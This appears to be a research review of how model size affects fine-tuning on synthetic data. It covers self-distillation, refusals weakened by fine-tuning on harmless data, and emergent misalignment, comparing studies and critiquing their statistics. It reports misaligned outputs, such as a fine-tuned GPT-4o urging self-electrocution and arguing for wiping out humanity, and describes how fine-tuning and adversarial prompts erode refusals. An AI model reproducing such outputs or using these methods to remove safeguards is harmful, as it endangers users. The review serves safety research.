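- On mathematics, Song and colleagues write that Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap under nearly all checks. Yet their results also list a gap of 3.4 points for the 0.5B model under one check, and the 1.5B Qwen2 had a gap of 5.3 points.
- On small sudoku puzzles, only models of about 70 billion parameters gained. Selection raised the accuracy of the 72B Qwen2 from 9% to 26%.
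- On factual questions, the gap was below one point at every size from 0.5B to 72B. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either.

Repeating the cycle brought little further gain. For Qwen1.5 models from 7B to 72B, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate regardless of size. A larger model can gain more from checking its own work, but it didn't keep gaining for longer in this experiment. The chance of finding a correct answer among many attempts also fell, a sign that the answers were becoming less diverse.

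Some newer small models do gain ability from data they generate themselves. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had Qwen3 models write eight answers per question, judge the answers themselves, and train on the selected ones. The 0.6B model gained 3.2 points in mathematics, 4.4 in science and 2.1 in coding. The 8B model gained more in mathematics (4.6) and coding (5.0) but less in science (2.7). Some of these gains may come from formatting. Song and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved their 7B and 14B models by more than selection could explain, because the models had learned to put answers in the expected form.

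*Self-Verified Distillation* suggests that question difficulty may have to match the model, because a small model fails on hard questions and a large one may already solve the easy ones. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, reach a related conclusion for a simple classifier with plenty of data and a near-perfect selector. They find that the best examples to keep are hard ones if the source is excellent and easy ones if it is poor. In self-training, the source is as weak as the model being trained, so a small model should start with easier problems than a large one if the theory carries over to language models.

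### The same model with more information

Several papers from 2026 use self-distillation to get a stronger source without a larger model. They give a copy of the target extra information in its prompt, such as a worked example, feedback or a correct solution, and then train the target to do as well without it. Many of these methods train the target to match the informed copy's token probabilities on the target's own answers, so they aren't ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

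These methods depend on how well a model uses its prompt, which generally improves with size. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the informed copy saw demonstrations of how to answer science questions. The method did worse than supervised fine-tuning for a 3B Qwen2.5, but four points better at 7B and seven points better at 14B. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found large improvements over GRPO for the larger Qwen3 models and slight ones for the smaller, but Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse than with GRPO. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), the advantage over GRPO was 3.9 points at 1.7B, 3.7 at 4B and 6.0 at 8B.

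*A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) suggests that improvement depends more directly on how far the informed copy, which receives extra information, outperforms the target before training than on model size. Across Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B, the final improvement was about 1.5 times this initial lead, and a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. Four models are very few for a law, but the result makes sense because a model of any size has a better source to imitate only if the extra information improves its informed copy.

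A model can improve without extra information if training makes its likely answers more likely. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a target model toward a distribution in which the probability of each response is raised to a power and rescaled. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and three wrong ones 20% each. Squaring and rescaling raises the right answer to 57%. If the right answer is one of those at 20%, it falls to 14%. This narrowing reduces diversity but can raise accuracy, though only where the model's most likely answer is already correct, which should be more common in larger models.

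The paper also compares two sources for this distribution, the target itself and a larger model. The target's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 15.4 points with itself as the source and by 9.8 with the larger model. On MATH-500, the gains were 10.1 and 8.5 points, respectively. Neither difference is statistically convincing, so the larger source had no clear advantage.

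*SD-Search* (2026) tested how this choice depends on target size, using questions that a model answers with the help of a search engine. Qwen2.5 targets learned either from a fixed 72B source or, in self-distillation, from themselves, using hindsight about their own attempts. At 1.5B, the 72B source raised the average score by 3.7 points over a baseline that used neither method, and self-distillation raised it by 2.5. The two methods tied at 3B. At 7B and 14B, the 72B source lowered the score by 0.3 and 0.5 points, while self-distillation still raised it, though by less at 14B than at 7B.

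*SD-Search* attributes the reversal to the fixed source, which limits the target as the target improves. The source was five times the size of the largest target, so the limit must reflect its skill at this task more than its parameter count. Li and colleagues' 14B and 32B targets did learn more from a 72B source than from a 3B source, but that experiment didn't compare the 72B source with the targets' own answers.

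## Does fine-tuning on generated data weaken refusals less in larger models?

A data set chosen to improve mathematics or coding usually contains nothing harmful, but training on it can still make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B both gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca, two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers (described in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). People wrote Dolly, but an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, so the finding covers synthetic data too.

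Fine-tuning also weakens refusals in newer models. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31% in models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics alone weakened refusals substantially in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful examples did.

Larger Llama 2 models resisted deliberate attacks no better than smaller ones. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on harmful examples cut refusals from 100% to about 1% in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The evidence on size is less clear when the training data is harmless.

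### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

One common explanation is that refusal training is shallow. Developers add it after the model has learned most of what it knows in pretraining, and it may change only a small part of the model's computation. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers from 2024 that describe this kind of brittleness.

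Research on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, makes the idea more concrete. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews several findings. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to a single direction in the activations. Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed that safety training relies on a small subspace of weight changes, which training for other tasks easily disturbs. Bach and colleagues (2025) observed that fine-tuning shifts safety structures without erasing them.

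Another explanation is that fine-tuning on text unlike the model's own changes its outputs in general, and refusals may disappear along with other behaviors. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest this is why human answers did so much damage in their experiments. The two explanations are compatible, since a large change should do more harm if refusals are easy to disturb.

Under either explanation, the measured damage depends on how firmly the model refused before fine-tuning. Suppose a model refuses a direct request 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1) and a deceptively worded one 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1). If fine-tuning divides both odds by five, the model still refuses the direct request 95% of the time but the deceptive one only 44%. A test that uses only direct requests could easily miss this change.

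### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues asked whether the damage comes from the content of the data or from the process of fine-tuning. They used Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, with 14,624 question-answer pairs from each of Dolly and Alpaca. Their harmfulness score was the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe instructions that a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning on the original answers raised this score substantially for both models on both data sets.

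Fraser and colleagues then had Llama 1B answer the same questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers, for five epochs (passes over the data) and with five random seeds. Harmfulness was far lower than after training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, it fell below the starting level after one epoch and finished slightly above it. After four epochs on Dolly's original answers, the harmfulness score was between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed. They plot the scores for self-generated answers but don't give the exact values.

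The questions and the fine-tuning method were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. The paper describes this as a contrast with human-written answers, but Alpaca's answers were also generated by a model. The self-generated answers seem to have been less harmful because the target model wrote them itself, rather than because they were model-generated.

This is a good experiment, but it used a very small model and did not include the 7B. It is also unclear whether the models were instruction-tuned to begin with. The paper says both were, but it links to the versions without instruction tuning, which would have had much less refusal training to lose.

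### Direct requests to the 8B and 70B Llamas

Schaffelder and Gatt tested the same fine-tuned Llamas whose perplexity and diversity they had measured. They used 886 direct harmful requests and 1,120 adversarial prompts that placed 40 of these requests in deceptive contexts. The judge scored each response for harm from 1 to 5. Schaffelder and Gatt call responses that scored 4 or 5 critically harmful, and the table shows the percentage of responses in this category.

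| Fine-tuned on answers by | 8B, direct | 70B, direct | 8B, adversarial | 70B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (not fine-tuned) | 1.3 | 5.5 | 38.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama 8B | 3.9 | 7.7 | 66.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama 70B | – | 5.9 | – | 21.9 |
| Llama 405B | – | 3.5 | – | 30.1 |
| four small models | 2.1 | 1.9 | 59.4 | 39.6 |
| four medium models | – | 4.5 | – | 28.8 |
| four large models | – | 6.0 | – | 50.8 |
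| humans | 47.2 | 23.7 | 54.5 | 48.4 |

On direct requests, fine-tuning on human answers was by far the most damaging. It raised the average harm score by 1.93 points for the 8B model and 0.90 for the 70B, while synthetic data raised it by averages of 0.06 and 0.01. These figures match the published tables, but the synthetic averages cover two training sets for the 8B and six for the 70B. Counting only the two sets used for both models, the 70B's average increase is still below 0.02.

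Synthetic data therefore left refusals of direct requests almost intact at both sizes, so the larger model could not have done much better. Size made a clear difference only with human data, where the 70B model's score rose about half as much as the smaller model's.

### Adversarial prompts and the size of the source

Fine-tuning made both models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts with every training set, including those that had barely changed the models' responses to direct requests.

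Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that the fine-tuned 8B model was less robust than the fine-tuned 70B. Across both kinds of prompts, 41% of the 8B's responses were critically harmful, compared with 26% of the 70B's. But the 70B's figure includes results from four training sets that were not used for the 8B. On the three sets used for both, the rates were 41% for the 8B and 33% for the 70B, up from 22% and 10% before fine-tuning. The 70B ended up safer because it started out safer, but its rate rose slightly more, by 23 percentage points compared with 19 for the 8B.

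On adversarial prompts alone, the rate of critically harmful responses rose by more percentage points for the 70B than for the 8B with each of the three shared datasets. Fine-tuning on text from the 8B Llama raised the rate by 50 points for the 70B and 28 for the 8B. It also multiplied the odds of such a response by about 11 for the 70B and 3 for the 8B, so comparing odds leads to the same conclusion.

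Fine-tuning on self-generated data weakened refusals less in the 70B model than in the 8B. It multiplied the 8B's odds of complying by about 3.2 on both direct and adversarial requests, though the increase on direct requests looks small because the 8B rarely complied with them before training. The 70B's odds rose by factors of about 1.1 on direct requests and 1.7 on adversarial ones. However, the 70B's training data also came from a larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trained model's size.

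For the 70B target, the rate of critically harmful responses to adversarial prompts depended heavily on the size of the source but didn't rise steadily with it. With a single Llama as the source, the rate fell from 64% to 22% as the source grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, then rose to 30% with the 405B. With a mixture of four sources, it fell from 40% with small models to 29% with medium ones, then rose to 51% with large ones.

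Schaffelder and Gatt describe a steady rise for mixtures because they focus on the "danger zone", responses that score at least 4 for both harm and quality. Their most striking figures are 36.3% for the 8B model trained on its own answers and 44.2% for the 70B model trained on the 8B's answers. Each figure is the model's share of the dangerous responses from a group of four models, not the percentage of its own responses that were dangerous. Each group contains the unmodified target model and the versions trained on single-source, multi-source and human data, so equally dangerous models would have 25% each.

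For the 8B model, 39.4% of the group's responses to adversarial prompts were in the danger zone. The model trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of those, which means about 57% of its responses were dangerous.

The 70B results are split into three groups, one for each source size, and the total number of dangerous responses differs between groups. The unmodified 70B appears in all three, so the fine-tuned versions can be compared with it. Versions trained on a single small, medium or large source produced about 3.8, 1.5 and 1.9 times as many dangerous responses as the unmodified model, respectively. Versions trained on mixtures produced about 2.1, 1.7 and 3.0 times as many. The mixtures' published shares of their groups' dangerous responses rise from 24% to 29% to 40%, but the first increase comes from a smaller group total.

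Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large source may encode its own robust safety rules, and that mixing several sources sends conflicting signals. They didn't test this, and it isn't obvious how answers to ordinary Dolly questions would carry such signals. They also suggest that a single small source may promote a more uniform safety policy, but that seems inconsistent with their finding that this source did the most damage.

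After training on the 8B's text, the 70B and the 8B had almost the same rate (64% and 66%). Perhaps the 70B picked up patterns from the 8B's text that make a model easier to deceive. Or this particular set of answers may weaken refusals in any model. Repeating the test with text from an 8B model in another family would help distinguish these explanations.

### How reliable are the harm scores?

All of these scores come from one judge, the unmodified 70B Llama, and Schaffelder and Gatt say human checks on a sample would strengthen the findings. The 1,120 adversarial prompts are variations on only 40 requests, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,120 separate requests would.

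The 8B model trained on human answers averaged 2.8 out of 5 for quality on direct requests, compared with 4.9 for the versions trained on synthetic data. One of its responses, a repetitive list of 52 items, received the highest score for harm and the lowest for quality. Such a response is a failure to refuse, but it would help someone less than a competent answer.

The quality scores may also be biased. When the same judge rated news summaries, it scored those written by humans about 1.06 points lower than those written by models. The judge could therefore mark down a model that writes more like a person for its style, which would make the harmful responses of models trained on synthetic data look more dangerous by comparison.

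Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more basic failure in a different judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3. After they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, it often answered safety questions with a single character, and the judge labeled many of these meaningless responses unsafe. A small model that easily loses the ability to answer could therefore be mistaken for one that has stopped refusing.

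### Other comparisons of target size

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on five harmless data sets. They trained each model for five epochs under four LoRA settings and tested it on 1,840 safety questions. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then declined. By the end, only the 1B model was more harmful on average than at the start. The two 8B models were close to their starting levels, and the 4B model, which had started out fairly harmful, had improved.

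Only the Llama pair suggests an advantage for larger models. In the Qwen pair, the smaller model became safer. The result also seems to conflict with the 19–31% harmful rates that *HyperSafe* reports for models of similar size. The two studies use different data and tests, and an 8B model's vulnerability depends on both.

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on data from the same source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 harmless question-answer pairs, which the researchers translated into eight languages. After fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests rose in some cases and fell in others, but it generally changed less in the 3B and 4B models than in the 0.6B to 1B models.

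After fine-tuning on the English data, Gemma 3 1B complied with 66% of harmful English requests, up from 30%, while Gemma 3 4B's compliance hardly changed. Llama 3.2 1B's compliance rose only from 35% to 38%. Qwen3 0.6B's compliance fell from 83% to 70%, but it also complied less with harmless requests, so the drop may reflect a general loss of ability. Testing only in English would have missed some large effects. For example, after fine-tuning on Portuguese data, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

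A smaller test used gentler training settings on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Compliance with English requests rose in the Llama model and generally fell in the Qwen3 models, as it had in the smallest models of each family. Size seems to affect how much compliance changes, while model family has more influence on whether it rises or falls.

One more comparison within a family extends above 14 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned three models on Dolly for one epoch and scored their responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 0.30, Qwen2.5 14B 0.20 and Qwen2.5 32B 0.22. The margins of error for the two Qwen models overlap, so more than doubling the size had no visible benefit. However, people wrote Dolly's answers, and the final scores alone don't show how much fine-tuning weakened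 each model's refusals.

Commercial models are harder to compare. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and saw a very different pattern than in the open models. They suspect that OpenAI applies additional safety measures during or after fine-tuning. OpenAI also has not disclosed the model's parameter count.

Reasoning data may carry a higher risk. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li, Mo and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning, especially long traces, can increase safety and privacy risks even more. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues included 10,000 science problems with written reasoning, and the large swings in their Qwen models came from the multiple-choice and yes/no data.

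Neither result shows how this risk changes with model size. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would suit a test of this, because they differ widely in size but share one source of data. The test would need each model's refusal rate before and after distillation, since the rate can't fall much in a model that had little refusal training.

### Size or distance from the model's own text?

For direct requests, how much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends more on how different the training text is from the target model's own text than on the target's size. Fraser and colleagues largely removed the damage by changing only the answers. In the Llama experiment, harm rose more with human text than with synthetic text, by about 1.9 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 70B. When both models were trained on the same synthetic text, the rise differed between them by less than 0.2 points.

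Even here, distance doesn't fully explain the results. Fine-tuning on human answers shifted the two Llamas' ordinary output by a similar proportion, but the 70B's harm score rose half as much as the other model's. Size may have a separate effect, but the LoRA settings could also explain this gap, as well as the differences in perplexity.

On adversarial prompts, distance predicts the damage much less reliably. Across the seven fine-tuned versions of the 70B, those whose output was less probable under the original model tended to be more vulnerable, with a rank correlation of 0.71 calculated from Schaffelder and Gatt's figures. Across the three versions of the 8B, the order was exactly reversed, with the model's own answers doing the most damage and human answers the least. These samples are too small to establish how distance affects vulnerability, but they show that self-generated data isn't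 automatically safe.

The size of the internal shift that fine-tuning causes in a model is also a poor guide to how its refusals change. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning shifted the activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. English data caused the largest shift in five of their six models, but the models trained on it often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. Smaller shifts accompanied more compliance in the Llama models and more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B.

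### Replaying generated safety data

Generated text can also protect refusals. A developer can mix examples of safe behavior into the fine-tuning data, but companies rarely publish the examples they used for the original safety training. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model generate substitutes by writing safety-related questions and answering them. They filtered the questions, used a separate guardrail model to find unsafe answers, and revised those answers. The resulting examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

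In theory, the mismatch between the original data and this substitute has two parts. Let $D_s$ and $\hat D$ be the distributions of the original and generated questions, $\mu_s$ the original answers, and $P_\theta$ the model's own. For the data before revision, the total mismatch is

$$\mathrm{KL}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

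The first part is small if the model asks similar questions, and the second if it learned its original safety training well.

Unrevised answers have no average effect on a model that hasn't yet changed, because the gradients on self-generated text cancel out. Once the task data starts to change the weights, the loss on these answers grows with the KL divergence from the original model to the tuned one, so training on them pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior on safety questions. The revised answers also teach the model to refuse requests it used to accept.

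Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on mathematics, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning. AEGIS and BeaverTails are published safety data sets that they mixed in at the same 10% rate for comparison.

| Target | No safety data | Generated by the target | AEGIS | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
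| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 14.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 0.58 | 3.62 | 31.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 10.70 | 11.78 | 42.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 13.68 | 12.81 | 43.42 |

The generated examples helped all four models. For OLMo 2, the only model whose original safety data is public, they worked about as well as that data (0.50% compared with 0.60%). BeaverTails, which is also labeled safety data, made three of the models much worse. For most combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but Mistral lost about nine points on pronoun resolution and four on medical questions.

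All four target models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether replay works better in larger models. The theory suggests it could, if larger models learned their original safety training more faithfully and therefore write better examples. A small model with weak refusals would need more of its answers revised and depend more on the guardrail model that finds the unsafe ones.

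## Are larger models more prone to broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning?

Emergent misalignment follows training on a narrow harmful task and shows up in answers to ordinary questions on other subjects, whereas weakened refusals matter when someone asks for harmful help. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

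Copies of GPT-4o tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone can't be the cause. The measured size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misaligned share was 20% on eight questions that Betley's group had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, 7.5% of the answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The misaligned model still refused 98% of openly harmful requests.

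This finding concerns synthetic data because language models wrote the training answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) state that all earlier demonstrations had used responses from a language model prompted to be incorrect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, finance and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct ones did not.

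Here GPT-4o was fine-tuned on answers it wrote itself, so a model's own text can misalign it. The zero-gradient argument doesn't apply, because GPT-4o was told to write wrong answers and the training examples omit that instruction.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in GPT-4o's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They found one feature that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning seems to bring out a character the model could already represent, instead of teaching it hostility from scratch. This explanation doesn't predict whether larger models are more or less prone to misalignment. A larger model may represent such a character more clearly, but it also has more capacity to learn that the bad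 advice is limited to one subject.

### Evidence that the largest models are most affected

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion total parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second random seed. They used LoRA at rank 32 and chose a learning rate for each model by standard rules. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

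One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In the response from DeepSeek-V3.1 tuned on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the response from the version tuned on insecure code, the speaker tracked the person down with a gun.

The table gives the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means insecure code did extra damage. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

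| Open model | Total parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
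| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only two of the open models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and the damage from insecure code across all 13 models, including GPT-4o.

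The correlation of 0.67 is very imprecise because it comes from only 13 models. Its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, or from a weak trend to a very strong one. The result also depends heavily on the largest models. When the two seeds are averaged and size is measured on a log scale, the correlation is 0.75 for all 13 models but 0.34 for the nine below 200 billion parameters. Part of that drop comes from the narrower range of sizes, and with only nine models, 0.34 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge both problems and suggest that there may be a threshold instead of a steady trend.

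GPT-4o is a weak data point in this fit. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size, so Schreiber and Goldstein rely on an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. They also report its damage as 2.38 points in the correlation but 13.4 percentage points (1.34 on the same scale) in their table of GPT-4o results. Using the smaller value barely changes the correlation.

Models of equal size also behaved very differently. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed about twice as much as its base version did, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas averaged 1.53 and −0.02. If there is a size threshold, models above it still don't reliably become misaligned.

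The ranking by size also depends on counting total parameters. Every open model in the study with more than 200 billion parameters is a mixture of experts, and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models use only 37 billion for each token. By active parameters, the dense 70-billion-parameter Llamas would be the largest open models tested. The experiment does not separate the effect of a large total from the effect of the mixture-of-experts architecture.

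### Medical advice and the supposed threshold

The size trend was stronger when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. The correlation between size and damage was 0.90, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.97. The correlation was 0.72 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods.

However, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on the sentence completions, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can misalign smaller models even when fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't, so 200 billion parameters can't be a general threshold for emergent misalignment.

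Some of this damage may not be emergent. The completions include questions about safety and harm, and a model that has learned to endanger patients could score badly on them just by doing what it was taught. This objection applies less to TruthfulQA, where only 7 of the 12 models got worse.

Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a comparison by Chua and colleagues (2025) of two Qwen3 models trained on medical data. About 42% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0–9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's. On insecure code, the 32-billion-parameter model showed no misalignment.

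### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every five training steps. For each of the seven open-model runs that ended in misalignment from insecure code, they looked for the latest copy whose alignment score didn't differ significantly from the secure-code version's. They also measured how much of the insecure-coding skill that copy had learned.

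On average, these copies had learned 93% of the skill, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% with one seed and 100% with the other by step 8 of about 40, before it became measurably misaligned. Most of the misalignment therefore came from training that added little to the skill. This is the basis for the paper's title and its main advice to stop training early.

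OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. GPT-4o kept 98% of the skill, and the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

Early stopping has limits. With 720 completions per model, a small gap may exist without being statistically significant. When models were fine-tuned on medical advice, the last safe checkpoint had reached on average only 39% of the total fall in training loss, and no model reached 90% without becoming misaligned.

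Early stopping can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. When a system prompt told the models to be malicious or evil, or asked for insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code version. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version.

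### A benchmark with no size trend up to 70 billion parameters

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE because earlier studies differed in their data, training settings and questions, and often used only a few questions. They fine-tuned eight dense models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 tuned models. The datasets include insecure code, wrong advice and faulty mathematics.

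EMERGE has 3,202 test items that cover eight behaviors, among them deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. For each dataset, Domingues and colleagues removed the test items on the subject of the training data, so that a model tuned on bad medical advice doesn't count as misaligned for giving more of it. Two judge models scored the answers. If a behavior appears in a share $r$ of answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

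$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer now shows the behavior. Because of the division, the same rise produces a larger shift when the starting rate is higher. For example, if a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 77% after, the shift is 0.425.

The table gives the average shift over the eight behaviors and the shift for deception alone.

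| Model | Parameters | Released | Average shift | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14B | Dec 2025 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | Dec 2024 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | Mar 2025 | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | Mar 2025 | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | Apr 2025 | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | Apr 2026 | 0.079 | 0.425 |
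| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | Aug 2026 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship with size. The correlation between the average shift and the logarithm of size, calculated from these figures, is about −0.15. With eight models, the 95% interval runs from −0.77 to 0.62, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong trend in either direction.

Comparisons within a model generation are more informative than the correlation. Gemma 3 shifted by the same amount, within the margin of error, at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 shifted slightly less at 32 billion than at 8 billion. However, each model had only one training run per dataset, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment a second seed sometimes changed a result greatly.

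Some of the differences between models may reflect lost ability, because a model that answers badly can look misaligned on items with a correct answer. Ministral, which shifted the most, also lost 6.7 percentage points on the capability tests. But the 4-billion-parameter Gemma lost almost as much ability and shifted far less, so lost ability can't account for the whole ranking.

### The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B

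The newest model in EMERGE barely changed on any dataset, and its overall rate of misaligned behavior rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Gemma 4, the second newest, has the second-smallest average shift. These results are consistent with newer models resisting emergent misalignment, but they don't establish it.

Domingues and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, that LoRA may have had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B than on the other models. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention to combine information from different tokens. The other 48 use a state-space model for this, which the LoRA settings left untouched.

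The model's other scores fit that explanation. Its ability, coherence and refusal rate all stayed within 0.2 percentage points of their starting values, whereas coherence fell by 11 to 27 points in the six older models. The training seems to have changed the model's behavior very little, rather than changing it in harmless ways, though Domingues and colleagues report that the training converged. Checking whether the model gives bad advice on its training subjects would show whether it learned to do so without generalizing to other subjects. Full fine-tuning would be another good test.

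Gemma 4 is different, because its deception score shifted by 0.425, about as much as the older models'. Its average is low because none of the other seven behaviors shifted by more than 0.07. Newer training may have protected it against most kinds of misalignment but not against deception.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

EMERGE covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only above 200 billion. The two studies' results on insecure code are similar in the size range they share. After training on insecure code, the eight EMERGE models gave, on average, no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. EMERGE's broader test found some change, including a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

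Both studies find that small models become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. They disagree more about how misalignment changes with model size, but a correlation of 0.90 across models of up to 671 billion parameters is compatible with little or no trend below 70 billion.

The studies also measure different things. Schreiber and Goldstein compare two tuned copies, which cancels out the general effects of fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues compare a tuned model with the original, though they also tuned copies on harmless answers and found shifts close to zero. Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, while Schreiber and Goldstein adjusted it. This difference could matter a lot, since lowering GPT-4o's learning rate removed three quarters of its misalignment.

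The one direct conflict is between Chua and colleagues, who found far more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B, and EMERGE, which found more in Qwen3-8B. EMERGE averages over 13 datasets, which could hide a size effect specific to medical data. It also scores only coherent answers, and Qwen3-8B's coherence fell by 27 percentage points, so that model's score is based on fewer and possibly unusual answers.

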